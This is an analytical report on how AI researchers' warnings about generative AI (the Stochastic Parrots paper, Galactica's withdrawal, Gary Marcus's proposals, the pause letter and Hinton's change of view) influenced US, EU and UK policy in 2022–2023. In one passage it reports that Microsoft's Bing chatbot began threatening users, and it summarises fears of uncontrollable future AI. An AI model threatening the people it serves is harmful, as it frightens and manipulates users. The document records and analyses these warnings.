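# How AI Researchers' Public Warnings Shaped Early Policy on Generative AI, 2022–2023

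## What would it mean for scientists to shape the AI policy agenda?

Generative artificial intelligence, or generative AI, is software that produces text, images, audio or computer code on request. The best-known kind, the large language model, learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next word. Predicting it well often depends on grammar, facts and the direction of an argument, so a model that does this well can also write essays and answer questions. This basic training doesn't check whether a sentence is true, which is one reason such systems can state falsehoods in fluent prose. On 30 November 2022, the San Francisco company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chat program built on one of its models.

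Over the next twelve months, scientists who had built or studied such systems warned about them in interviews, opinion pieces, open letters and social media posts. During that time, governments in Washington, Brussels and London took up AI with unusual speed. Whether the warnings caused that speed depends on what counts as a cause, a question that researchers of politics and the press have studied for half a century.

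The scientists came mostly from machine learning, the field that builds software that learns from data, and from natural language processing, which applies such software to human language. Many had also worked in industry. Geoffrey Hinton, a University of Toronto professor whose work on neural networks underlies today's systems, had spent a decade at Google. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell had led Google's AI ethics research team together until a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models led to their departures. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist retired from New York University, had co-founded two AI companies and sold one to Uber. Others worked mainly in universities: Yoshua Bengio in Montreal, Stuart Russell at Berkeley, and the linguist Emily Bender at the University of Washington. These careers gave many of the warnings an insider's authority, but also gave critics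 a reason to ask about the scientists' own interests. Not everyone in the field agreed with the warnings. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thought the talk of extinction was badly mistaken.

### Agendas, news and frames

A policy agenda is the short list of problems that officials and lawmakers are seriously dealing with at a given time. In a 1984 book, the political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account of how a problem gets onto it. He described three streams that run more or less independently. In the first, people come to see conditions as problems. In the second, specialists develop solutions, often long before anyone wants them. The third is politics, which includes elections, the public mood and pressure from organised interests. An issue reaches the agenda when someone joins all three during a brief opening,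 which Kingdon called a policy window.

Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and "Windows" of Opportunity*, an open textbook chapter, includes the familiar case of Hurricane Katrina. The 2005 storm exposed how unprepared every level of American government was. One workable remedy was to let the federal emergency agency move supplies before a state asked for them. Public anger made it hard for politicians to do nothing, and Congress changed the agency's powers. The same proposal might have failed in a quiet year.

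Policy windows also close. On 16 May 2023 senators and witnesses at a Judiciary Committee hearing discussed licences for AI developers and a new federal regulator. Two years later, the R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) described that spring's debate as far more driven by fear than the one that replaced it. R Street is a think tank that favours light regulation, and what it calls "fear" others would call concern, but the change of mood it describes fits Kingdon's account.

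Scientists can help shape a policy agenda in more than one role. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026), a review of the research, distinguishes visible participants, such as advocates and lobbyists, from hidden ones, such as analysts and academics, who usually supply ideas out of public view. It also describes two other roles. Policy entrepreneurs promote a solution and attach it to a problem when the chance comes. Problem brokers, a term from the political scientist Åsa Knaggård, work only on getting others to see something as a public problem, and leave the remedy open. In 2023 many AI researchers left the hidden role and acted as both entrepreneurs and brokers. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 (the pause letter) fit the entrepreneur role because it proposed a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. The one-sentence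 extinction statement that the Center for AI Safety published on 30 May was closer to problem brokering, since it named a danger but no measure against it.

Kingdon's vocabulary is easy to use loosely. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 3,459 peer-reviewed articles that cited his framework between 2014 and 2022, but their coders judged that only 334 applied it. They also repeat an older complaint that scholars use Kingdon's terms without agreeing on their definitions. Saying that ChatGPT "opened a window" therefore describes 2023 fairly but explains it poorly, unless one can say who joined which solution to which problem.

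Newspapers and broadcasters also have an agenda, which is the set of topics they cover. If a town's paper leads on burglaries for a month, residents may well name crime when a pollster asks what worries them, even if burglaries have not risen. In the classic test, *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 registered voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. The voters had not firmly decided how to vote, and were asked what government should concentrate on. McCombs and Shaw then measured how prominently the nine newspapers, magazines and television networks serving the town covered the same issues. The voters' ranking of the issues matched the media's almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.967 for major news items. Voters' rankings also tended to follow the news as a whole more closely than news about the party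 they leaned towards, which counts against the idea that people notice only what suits them.

McCombs and Shaw's famous result is weaker than its reputation suggests. The correlation compares a group of voters with a group of news outlets across a handful of issues, and it doesn't show whether editors led the public or followed it. McCombs and Shaw themselves wrote that it was not proof. It supports a limited claim, which they took from the political scientist Bernard Cohen, that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". This gives scientists with a warning only part of what they need, because coverage may get people thinking about AI without drawing their attention to any particular danger.

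The other half is framing. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined it as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them stand out, so as to promote a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgment or a remedy. He illustrated it with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who told people that a disease would kill 600 and offered a choice between two programmes. When the safe option was described as saving 200 people, 72 percent chose it. When the same option was described as 400 people dying, 22 percent did.

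Entman thought what a frame leaves out may matter as much as what it includes. Before the Gulf War of 1991, he argued, American news presented a lively debate between going to war soon and trying sanctions first, with war probably later. Negotiation was outside that debate, received little publicity and so gained few supporters. He also cautioned that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced readers.

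### Three framings of the danger

The warnings of 2022 and 2023 fall into three framings, each with its own problem and its own culprit.

In the present-harms framing, AI is already doing damage through biased systems, the use of people's writing and images without consent, poor conditions for the workers who label data and filter out abuse, and the concentration of power in a few companies. On this view, the harms result from how those companies behave, so the natural remedies are openness about training data, enforcement of existing law and limits on corporate power. Gebru, Bender and Mitchell were the best-known advocates of this framing.

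The unreliability framing focuses on companies releasing systems that state falsehoods fluently and make disinformation and fraud easy. Marcus was its most persistent advocate. People who see the problem this way tend to ask for testing before release, outside audits and perhaps a regulator with the power to block a release.

The extinction framing concerns future AI systems that people cannot control, with human extinction as the worst outcome. Hinton, Bengio and Russell gave it scientific credibility. In this framing, the danger comes from a race to build ever more capable systems before anyone knows how to govern them, and the remedies include safety research, international agreements and a halt to the largest training runs.

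Many researchers held two of these views, and some held all three. Marcus signed the pause letter. Hinton and Bengio worried about disinformation as well as extinction. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots," the paper that preceded Gebru's and Mitchell's departures from Google, dealt with both bias and the ease with which fluent text fools readers. The researchers disagreed largely over which danger deserved senators' limited time, and on Entman's account that dispute matters because the remedies differ.

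### American policy before ChatGPT

The US government had been writing about AI for years by then. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) analysed 63 AI policy documents that it published between 2016 and 2020 and identified as strategically important. He read about 2,300 pages and sorted more than 4,100 paragraphs by their problems, solutions and framings.

Of the 63 documents, 57 discussed ethics and 59 discussed innovation. But when Schiff compared how often each document mentioned each framing, innovation led in 40 and ethics in 12. Ethical language appeared mostly in introductions and mission statements, and less often in discussions of specific measures. The most commonly cited problem was the risk of missing out on AI's benefits. Four kinds of solution made up 53 percent of the total: cooperation (mostly between government and industry), research and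 adoption, access to data, and training workers. Even words such as "trust" often served a commercial purpose, since officials wanted the public to trust AI so that people would use it.

| What Schiff counted in the 63 documents | Documents |
|---|---|
| Innovation discussed at all | 59 |
| Ethics discussed at all | 57 |
| Innovation the leading frame | 40 |
| Ethics the leading frame | 12 |
| Fairness or bias raised as a problem | 41 |
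| Public engagement proposed as a solution | 24 |

Schiff offers several explanations. Some remedies, such as redistribution or strict precaution, went beyond what American policymakers would accept. Others had not been worked out in technical terms; in 2019 the federal standards agency reported wide agreement that AI standards should include ethics but no clarity on how. Each agency also interpreted its ethical duties in terms of its usual work, so a road-safety regulator could handle the safety of driverless cars but had no tools for addressing inequality.

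In an endnote, Schiff lists problems he left out of his ranking because they came up fewer than 63 times in all, less than once per document. They include artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks), monopolies and misinformation. Each is a central worry in one of the three framings, but policy documents rarely mentioned any of them before 2021. Schiff also found almost no trace of the well-publicised fears of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Bias, by contrast, already appeared in 41 documents. A passage on bias in a 2023 policy paper is therefore weak evidence that that year's warnings had any effect, while a passage on losing control of AI is somewhat better evidence that something had changed.

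The baseline is limited because one person did all the coding and the series stops two years before ChatGPT. Nearly all the documents also came from the executive branch, so they provide little evidence about Congress. Schiff's later work, which Signé reviews, found that public attention to AI on social media led lawmakers' attention, but only when the public was discussing the economy, not ethics. Scientists who hoped to reach lawmakers through public alarm therefore had some reason to doubt that every kind of alarm would work.

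### Four signs of influence

Suppose a researcher says in public that companies should need a licence to train the most powerful models. One might later find any of four signs, from weakest to strongest, that she made a difference.

1. Her warning turns up in a policy document. A passage that quotes, names or closely follows a scientist's warning is a textual trace. It shows that an official had come across the warning, or one very like it.
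2. Officials consult her: a committee calls her as a witness, or a minister invites her to a meeting. She now has a chance to persuade, though officials also invite experts to lend weight to plans they have already made.
3. A bill or official plan follows her request, in this case by proposing licences.
4. A binding rule does so, and companies have to comply.

Many proposals never become binding rules. Kingdon designed his framework to explain how issues reach the agenda. Signé describes later research that had to add a separate stage for adoption, where vetoes, party numbers, and bargaining among people who played no part in raising the issue can block a proposal. Scientists can therefore be decisive in getting an issue onto the agenda but have no influence on whether a rule is adopted.

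Even a binding rule that matches a scientist's request may not have resulted from it. Legislators may have been drafting the rule before she spoke, so the dates matter. Or someone more powerful may have wanted the same thing. Signé cites work that treats the largest technology companies as "super policy entrepreneurs", able to push some AI issues forward and others back, offer their own products as the solution, and pay for lobbying and research. If a scientist and a company both ask for the same licensing requirement, its adoption alone doesn't show whose request influenced legislators.

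The dates below cover the main warnings, product releases and government actions from June 2022 to November 2023.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 June 2022 | *The Washington Post* reports a Google engineer's claim that the company's chatbot LaMDA is sentient |
| 17 June 2022 | Gebru and Mitchell respond in an opinion piece in the same newspaper |
| 4 October 2022 | The White House publishes its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights |
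| 15 November 2022 | Meta releases Galactica, a language model for science, and withdraws the public demo two days later |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 6 December 2022 | EU member governments agree their position on the AI Act |
| 26 January 2023 | The US standards agency NIST publishes its AI Risk Management Framework |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute publishes the pause letter |
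| 29 March 2023 | The British government publishes its white paper on AI regulation |
| 31 March 2023 | Italy's data protection authority announces a temporary block on ChatGPT |
| 1 May 2023 | Hinton's departure from Google becomes public |
| 4 May 2023 | Vice President Kamala Harris meets the heads of four AI companies |
| 16 May 2023 | A US Senate Judiciary subcommittee holds the hearing "Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence" |
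| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement |
| 14 June 2023 | The European Parliament adopts its position on the AI Act |
| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies make voluntary commitments at the White House |
| 25 July 2023 | Bengio and Russell testify to the Senate Judiciary subcommittee |
| 13 September 2023 | Senator Chuck Schumer holds the first of his closed AI Insight Forums |
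| 30 October 2023 | President Joe Biden signs an executive order on AI |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Britain hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park |

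## What did language researchers warn about around the release of ChatGPT?

Language researchers had made most of their case before ChatGPT existed. In October 2020, Bender, Gebru, Mitchell and Bender's student Angelina McMillan-Major submitted a paper to a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. They asked whether language models could be too big. The largest model of 2019 had about 8 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. By early 2021, the largest had 1.6 trillion.

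### The Stochastic Parrots paper

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) began with environmental harm. It cited an estimate that training one model, including an automated search for its best design, had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. An average person accounts for about 5 tonnes a year. Google engineers soon argued that the true figure was a small fraction of the estimate, because the search had used a small stand-in model and more efficient chips than the estimate assumed. Bender and colleagues also argued that the people harmed were not the people who benefited. Residents of the Maldives would lose coastline to the warming that ever larger English models add to, while nobody was building comparable models in Dhivehi, their language.

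Bender and colleagues' argument about training data was longer and has held up better. They explained why even a huge collection of web text doesn't represent everyone. OpenAI had built the training set for GPT-2, an ancestor of ChatGPT, from pages that Reddit users linked to. A 2016 survey had found that 67 percent of Reddit's American users were men and 64 percent were between 18 and 29. Harassment pushed some groups off the large sites, and web crawlers were less likely to find the smaller ones where they gathered. Filtering then removed more text. The developers of one widely used collection threw out every page containing any of about 400 listed words, most of them sexual, and so lost many pages that gay and transgender people had written for one another. Bender and colleagues credited that observation to William Agnew, who later made a very similar one about Galactica.

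A model trained on slanted text picks up the slant, and people who publish the model's output add more slanted text to the web for the next model to learn from. Bender and colleagues doubted that testing could catch all of this. Auditors have to know beforehand which groups to check for, and automatic detectors of abusive language tended to flag harmless sentences that mentioned marginalised people. They recommended budgeting for documentation from the start and collecting only as much text as that budget would allow them to document.

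"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" took its title from its argument about meaning. When people read, they imagine someone who wrote the words and meant something by them, which is true of human writing. A language model, the paper argued, learns only which forms of words go together, and joins them by probability "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". Readers supply the meaning themselves, and nobody is accountable for whether the text is true. The paper described how researchers had got GPT-3 to write posts as a conspiracy theorist, which extremists could use to make a recruitment forum look busy. It also cited the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them".

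This argument contains two claims that have held up very differently. The first is that fluent text will mislead readers. The second is that, in the machines, "no actual language understanding is taking place". Bender and colleagues supported the second claim with experiments in which models' scores on comprehension tests dropped once researchers removed accidental clues from the questions. They also relied on a theoretical argument, which Bender had made earlier with the linguist Alexander Koller, that a system with access only to the form of language cannot learn its meaning.

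They asked fellow researchers to weigh costs before starting a project, describe their data, and hold "pre-mortems", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why. Near the end of the paper, they wondered whether any policy could effectively govern the use of such models.

Gebru's departure from Google made the paper famous. According to Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots*, the company fired her nine days before the conference accepted the paper, after she refused to take her name off it. Google's managers maintained that she had resigned. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021. When Google lost $100 billion in market value in a day after its chatbot Bard made a mistake in a promotional video, Tech Brew's *How Google's 2021 AI ethics debate foreshadowed the future* (2023) presented the paper as an early warning.

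### LaMDA and the press

In June 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, told The Washington Post that the company's unreleased chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Google had dismissed his claim and put him on paid leave after he took it to outside experts. Lemoine worked on responsible AI and knew roughly how the system was built, so his case suggested that even experts could fall for the illusion that Bender and colleagues had described.

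Other experts rejected Lemoine's claim that a Google chatbot was sentient within days, and the argument turned to who had encouraged it. Fortune's *Google AI researcher's sentient chatbot claims ridiculed by experts* (2022) records a Twitter exchange between Bender and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher at OpenAI. Brundage did not think OpenAI's public comments had contributed to Lemoine's confusion. Bender replied sarcastically that OpenAI evidently thought its claims of progress towards general intelligence through ever larger language models had no effect on what people believed about those models.

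On 17 June, Gebru and Mitchell (2022), in *We Warned Google that people might believe AI was sentient*, told readers of the *Post* that Lemoine had done what their paper predicted. They wrote that people perceive a mind when they are looking at pattern matching. They asked engineers to build models for specific needs and judge them by how well they met those needs, and asked journalists to hold companies to account instead of being dazzled, but they did not ask for a law. Hot Air's *We warned Google that people might believe AI was sentient* (2022) excerpted the piece for conservative readers the day it came out, and AlterNet's *These former Google researchers warned about the limits of artificial intelligence* (2022) summarised it for left-leaning readers.

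Bender treated news coverage as part of the problem. In April 2022, after *The New York Times Magazine* ran a long feature on GPT-3, she posted a detailed reply asking readers to resist the urge to be impressed. During the Lemoine affair, she told the *Post* that words such as "learning" and "neural nets" invite a false comparison with the brain. In a March 2022 paper, she and her colleague Chirag Shah argued against replacing search engines with language models, because people looking for information need to compare sources and make sense of them, and a single generated answer takes that away. A year later she and her co-authors on the parrots paper replied to the pause letter. Her requests were mostly about how people talk about and report on AI, which made them hard to turn into legislation.

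### Galactica

On 15 November 2022 Meta and Papers with Code, a site that links research papers to their software, released Galactica online, a language model they had trained on 48 million papers, textbooks and reference works. Meta promoted it as able to summarise papers, solve mathematical problems, generate wiki articles and write scientific code. In *Generating research papers reveals our cliches*, a scholar who tried the model quoted LeCun's announcement, in which he wrote that it wouldn't write papers by itself but would "greatly reduce your cognitive load".

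Galactica was a strong model for its time. AI Business' *Meta's Galactica AI Criticized as 'Dangerous' for Science* gives its score on a set of hard mathematics problems as 20.4 percent, compared with 8.8 percent for a much larger Google model. But scientists tested it on subjects they knew. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, found citations to papers that did not exist, some under the names of real researchers. Marcus had it write a Wikipedia entry on himself and judged 85 percent of the result false. Others got it to write an encyclopedia-style history of bears in space. According to Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It's Broken and Terrible*, Agnew found that the queries "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS" returned nothing, presumably because of a filter.

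They posted these results on Twitter. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Galactica* collected the reactions. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech suggested that Meta shouldn't have named its model after the Encyclopedia Galactica, the all-knowing reference work of science fiction, unless people could trust it. Black expected the invented text to slip into real submissions, where reviewers would struggle to detect it, and researchers to find themselves cited for papers they had never written. Bender called the release pseudoscience.

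Meta took the Galactica demo down early on Thursday 17 November. The timing suggests that press coverage didn't force the decision. The first report, in The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022), noted the same day that the demo was already offline, and *Vice* led with the withdrawal. Futurism's *Language Moron*, which drew on Marcus's newsletter, also treated Galactica as finished. The critics seem to have reached Meta's researchers directly, on the site both groups used, and the press then reported on an argument that was largely over.

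People at Meta accepted that the criticism had caused the withdrawal but disagreed about whether it was fair. LeCun posted that it was "no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" According to *Who Killed Galactica?* (Shabutdinov, 2024), he told Black, "*YOU* killed it." He compared Galactica to a driving assistant, which helps a driver who stays in charge, and argued that the mass misuse of language models that people had predicted for years had mostly not happened. Analytics India Magazine's *Meet the AI Genius Who is Obsessed with LLMs* quotes his remark, made after ChatGPT appeared, that ChatGPT invented things just as often as Galactica but drew no such "vitriol".

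The complaint about ChatGPT is fair, though Meta had offered Galactica for scientific work, where a made-up reference does more damage than in casual writing. The driving comparison is weaker, because a driver can see the road, whereas someone who asks for a summary of an unfamiliar field can't easily notice that a source is missing. Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's AI research, said in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) that Galactica fabricated less than other models did, and that people had wrongly expected a finished product. Meta had encouraged that expectation with its own list of what Galactica could do. Ross Taylor of the Galactica team was franker. Willison (2023) quotes him as saying that eight overstretched people had released the demo "without checks". In his newsletter, *Artists Rebel Against AI, One Weird Trick Beats Go Model*, the machine-learning researcher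 Andrew Ng supported the Galactica researchers but wanted more careful testing before a release.

Galactica's critics changed what Meta did next. When the company released its LLaMA models in February 2023, researchers had to fill in a form to get them. Asked why, LeCun said that after Galactica people had "told us this was going to destroy the fabric of society". Within about a week of the release, someone posted a link to the model files on the message board 4chan, and anyone could download them.

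That leak, not Galactica, caught the attention of Congress. On 6 June 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the US Senate subcommittee on privacy and technology, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask what risk assessment Meta had done before releasing LLaMA. They noted that ChatGPT refused to write a note from a supposed son in trouble asking for money, while LLaMA wrote it. Their letter did not mention Galactica, and no legislator appears to have commented on its withdrawal at the time. When the California congressman Ted Lieu raised the alarm in *I'm a Congressman Who Codes. A.I. Freaks Me Out* (*The New York Times*, 23 January 2023), his example was ChatGPT, which had written his opening paragraph. Scientists changed Meta's conduct over Galactica within two days, but the case therefore shows none of the four signs of influence on government.

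### Marcus's proposals after ChatGPT

Marcus wrote a newsletter and had no employer to consider when he spoke publicly. In an essay on 12 December 2022, he called the new systems a "real and imminent threat to the fabric of society". Communications of the ACM reprinted the essay as *Hoping for the Best as AI Evolves*, and Marcus adapted it for Scientific American as *AI Platforms like ChatGPT Are Easy to Use but Also Potentially Dangerous*.

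He argued that language models would make propaganda cheaper. The models produce text whether or not it is true, which he called a defect for an ordinary user but an advantage for a propagandist. Russian operators had spent over a million dollars a month on their campaign around the 2016 American election. By late 2022, anyone could obtain a custom model for less than $500,000 and run it for almost nothing. He cited one early piece of evidence: Stack Overflow, the site where programmers answer one another's questions, had just banned ChatGPT's answers because too many were wrong and there were too many to check.

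He proposed that platforms remove and label misleading machine-written text, that governments consider treating mass-produced falsehoods somewhat like libel, that websites verify accounts more strictly, and that researchers combine language models with older software, such as databases, that can check facts. Most of these proposals addressed misinformation from any tool, and few would have restrained OpenAI.

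The emphasis shifted after Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023 and the chatbot began threatening users. That month, in *Is it time to hit the pause button on AI?*, Marcus and Michelle Rempel Garner rejected both leaving companies alone and banning the research outright. They wanted research to continue while governments paused the large-scale release of chatbots until regulators had a way to judge their safety. They modeled this on drug approval, in which a company tests a medicine on a few people, then on more, and sells it only after satisfying a regulator. Rempel Garner was a serving Canadian member of parliament and a former cabinet minister, so the warning came from a legislator as well as a researcher. Their proposal appeared about a month before the pause letter and differed from it, because a halt to training would have left ChatGPT on sale.

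Marcus told Marketplace in *Without AI regulation, the “information apocalypse” looms, expert says* (2023) that he had signed the letter anyway because of misinformation, and that he feared the 2024 election would be a "train wreck". On 18 April, he and Anka Reuel, a doctoral student at Stanford, called in *The Economist* for a neutral, non-profit international agency for AI that would include governments, companies and academics and seek both rules and technical fixes. When Hinton left Google two weeks later, Marcus wrote that Hinton had independently reached much the same position, and appealed to philanthropists for money. By then, Marcus's proposals had moved in four months from content moderation to an international agency, an idea he would present to the Senate in May.

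### Sceptics who doubted the flood

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, then his doctoral student, started the newsletter *AI Snake Oil* in August 2022. They agreed with Marcus about what the models were. In a post of 6 December they called ChatGPT a "bullshit generator", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech meant to persuade without regard for truth. But they also said it was useful for tasks whose results a user can easily check, such as some programming, and for tasks where truth hardly matters, such as writing fiction.

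They disagreed with Marcus about the danger of a flood of misinformation. In March 2023, after the LLaMA leak, they argued that the hard part of a disinformation campaign is getting people to see and believe a falsehood, and that language models help little with that. Marcus had a partial answer. He cited a 2016 RAND report on Russia's "firehose of falsehood", whose operators care less about convincing anyone of a given story than about leaving people unsure what to trust, and for that purpose volume is enough. If propaganda works that way, the ease of generating text matters a great deal. If it depends on people believing each falsehood, that ease matters much less, and regulators would do better to watch the platforms that distribute the falsehoods.

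Narayanan and Kapoor's requests were modest. In September 2022, they published a list of 18 common failings in news coverage of AI, based on more than 50 articles. These included repeating a company's claims without an outside view and crediting software with work people did. In June 2023, they asked companies to publish regular reports on how people were misusing their products, so that the debate about harm could draw on data.

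### The warnings in late 2026

The claims about what language models could never do have fared worst. In 2022 Marcus wrote that such systems "have no way to reason". In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a 24-year-old problem about how closely fast methods can approximate the best answer to a hard puzzle. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, a theorist who had worked on the problem for years, found a completely new construction in the proof. It would be a poor description of the proof to say that the AI recombined familiar strings of words. LeCun made the narrower claim that making language models larger will not by itself produce general intelligence. According to Semafor, that view was still close to consensus in January 2026. The proof doesn't settle it, because today's systems also learn by trial and error and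 use other software as they work. Marcus's proposal to join language models to older tools looks better than his diagnosis, because OpenAI released a version of the proof that a conventional program can check line by line.

Bender's claim about understanding is harder to refute because it rests on a definition. If meaning requires a speaker with intentions, no test score can show that a model understands language. But then the claim doesn't predict what models will be able to do, although many readers in 2022 thought it did.

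The critics were right about fabrication, and Black was right about the details. In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers over a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and courts in many countries have since dealt with similar filings. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting machine-written text, reported about a hundred invented citations in papers accepted by NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Expert reviewers had missed them, as Black had predicted. Newer systems can look up sources and make such errors less often, but people rely on them far more and check them less.

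The warning about bias has also held up, in a form close to the one in the parrots paper. In an experiment published in *Nature* in 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models the same statements in African American English and in standard American English, without mentioning race. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict them in hypothetical trials. The same models were often complimentary when asked directly about Black people. Their developers had trained away the prejudice that people knew to test for but left the rest, which is the weakness Bender and colleagues had identified in bias audits. The models tested are now old, so the experiment is better evidence about the method of correction than about the size of the problem today.

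Marcus's forecast for the 2024 election was wrong, or at least early. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 known cases of AI-made political material from that year's elections worldwide. They found no intent to deceive in about half, and most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. Two years later there was far more of this material. Nieman Lab (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads*, reported one count of spending on such ads in the November midterms that was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. Some of the ads used AI as a harmless substitute for stock footage, and others were deepfakes, including a fabricated monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. Marcus had expected troll farms and swindlers, but the buyers were American campaigns and their allies. They could pay to show the ads to voters, so they avoided the distribution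 problem that Narayanan and Kapoor had thought would hold propagandists back.

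## How did extinction become the scientists' best-known warning?

Until March 2023, the AI researchers who reached the public talked mostly about bias, false but fluent text, and propaganda. By June, their best-known warning was that AI might wipe out humanity. Two open letters and two famous scientists who publicly changed their minds brought about this change in about nine weeks.

### The pause letter

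The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March but became public on 28 March, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute is a non-profit that has campaigned since 2014 against large-scale risks from new technology. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories did not quickly agree to a public and verifiable pause, the signatories wanted governments to impose one. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and independent experts would audit compliance. Other AI research could continue, and companies could keep selling the systems they already had.

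The signatories argued that nobody was planning for what the laboratories were building. They described an "out-of-control race" to build increasingly powerful "digital minds" that not even their makers could understand or reliably control. They asked four questions, about propaganda, the automation of jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and the loss of control of civilisation. Only the last two belong to the extinction framing. The signatories also cited OpenAI's recent statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and said that point had come.

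The letter ended with a list of measures for governments to adopt, including new AI regulators, tracking of the most capable systems and of large stocks of computing power, watermarks for machine-made content, audits, legal liability and public funding for safety research. No laboratory adopted the pause the letter called for.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI non-profits. Other signatories, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, saw it only when the institute asked them to sign. Someone shared the letter on social media before the institute was ready, and pranksters added false names. More than 1,000 people signed in the first days, and the total is now 31,810.

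The letter's first footnote listed 12 works as evidence that AI could pose profound risks, among them "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". Within days some of the cited researchers objected. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose cited paper argued that the AI already in use could worsen dangers such as climate change and nuclear war, told Reuters that AI need not reach human level to do that (Coulter, 2023). Margaret Mitchell complained that nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful than GPT-4". The institute replied that the amount of computation used in training was a reasonable measure.

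Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who leads the institute, told Reuters that citing a paper meant only that the paper supported that one sentence. That is a fair account of citation, but the parrots paper didn't support the sentence that cited it. The sentence was about systems with "human-competitive intelligence", and the paper had argued that language models understand nothing.

On 31 March, Gebru, Bender and two colleagues (2023) called the letter "fearmongering and AI hype" in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They linked it to longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is among the most important moral tasks, and said it ignored harms already happening: exploited workers, data theft, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They also objected to the phrase "digital minds", which they said shifts responsibility from companies to machines.

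They wanted laws requiring companies to label synthetic media, disclose their training data and model designs, and answer for what their products produce. They also wanted artists, gig workers and migrants subject to automated border checks to have a say. They agreed with the letter about watermarks but charged that it addressed none of the present harms. That charge goes too far, since the letter's first two questions concerned propaganda and jobs, but the letter did leave out data workers and the use of people's work without consent.

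### Why people signed

For *Why They're Worried* (2023), the MIT students Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 early signatories of the letter, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Almost none had expected a pause, and one had not read the whole letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but signed because the famous names gave the letter a chance of public impact.

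The letter's signatories wanted attention. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, wanted to reach regulators because he thought that without them a thousand signatures would change nothing. Peter Reiner of the University of British Columbia thought the letter helped cautious companies justify their caution. Others wanted the public to take notice.

Most of the signatories interviewed did not expect an apocalypse, either. Job losses came up in most of the interviews. Signatories also worried about propaganda, voice-cloning fraud, people's attachment to chatbots, the concentration of power in a few companies, and the treatment of content moderators in poor countries. Winfield called the whole business "just bad engineering" and asked people to imagine a railway run on the motto "move fast and break things". Andrew Barto, a pioneer of training software by trial and error, said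 no civil engineer would build a new kind of bridge and let the public test it. James Koppel, a software researcher, was among the exceptions. He thought even a 1 percent chance of human extinction was reason enough to stop.

The sample is small and leaves out everyone who didn't reply to a student's email, but it shows how a joint letter can mislead. Readers could easily assume that everyone who signed agreed with the letter's description of the danger, when many signed to draw public attention to AI in general. Some shared the concerns that Gebru and her colleagues accused the letter of neglecting.

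### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

On 1 May, Cade Metz reported in *The New York Times* that Hinton had left Google so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI. Hinton told Metz that part of him regretted his life's work. He had not signed the pause letter, or the milder letter that 19 current and former leaders of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence released a few days after it, because he did not want to criticise companies in public while Google employed him. On Twitter the same day, Hinton denied that he had left to attack Google and said it had behaved responsibly. Sara Brown of MIT's Sloan School of Management reported that he also gave his age, 75, as a reason for leaving.

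He had thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or more. He changed his mind in 2022, when he saw Google and OpenAI train much larger models and began to suspect that what went on inside them was in some ways better than what goes on in a brain. "I have suddenly switched my views", he told *MIT Technology Review* in an interview that Fortune (2023) quoted.

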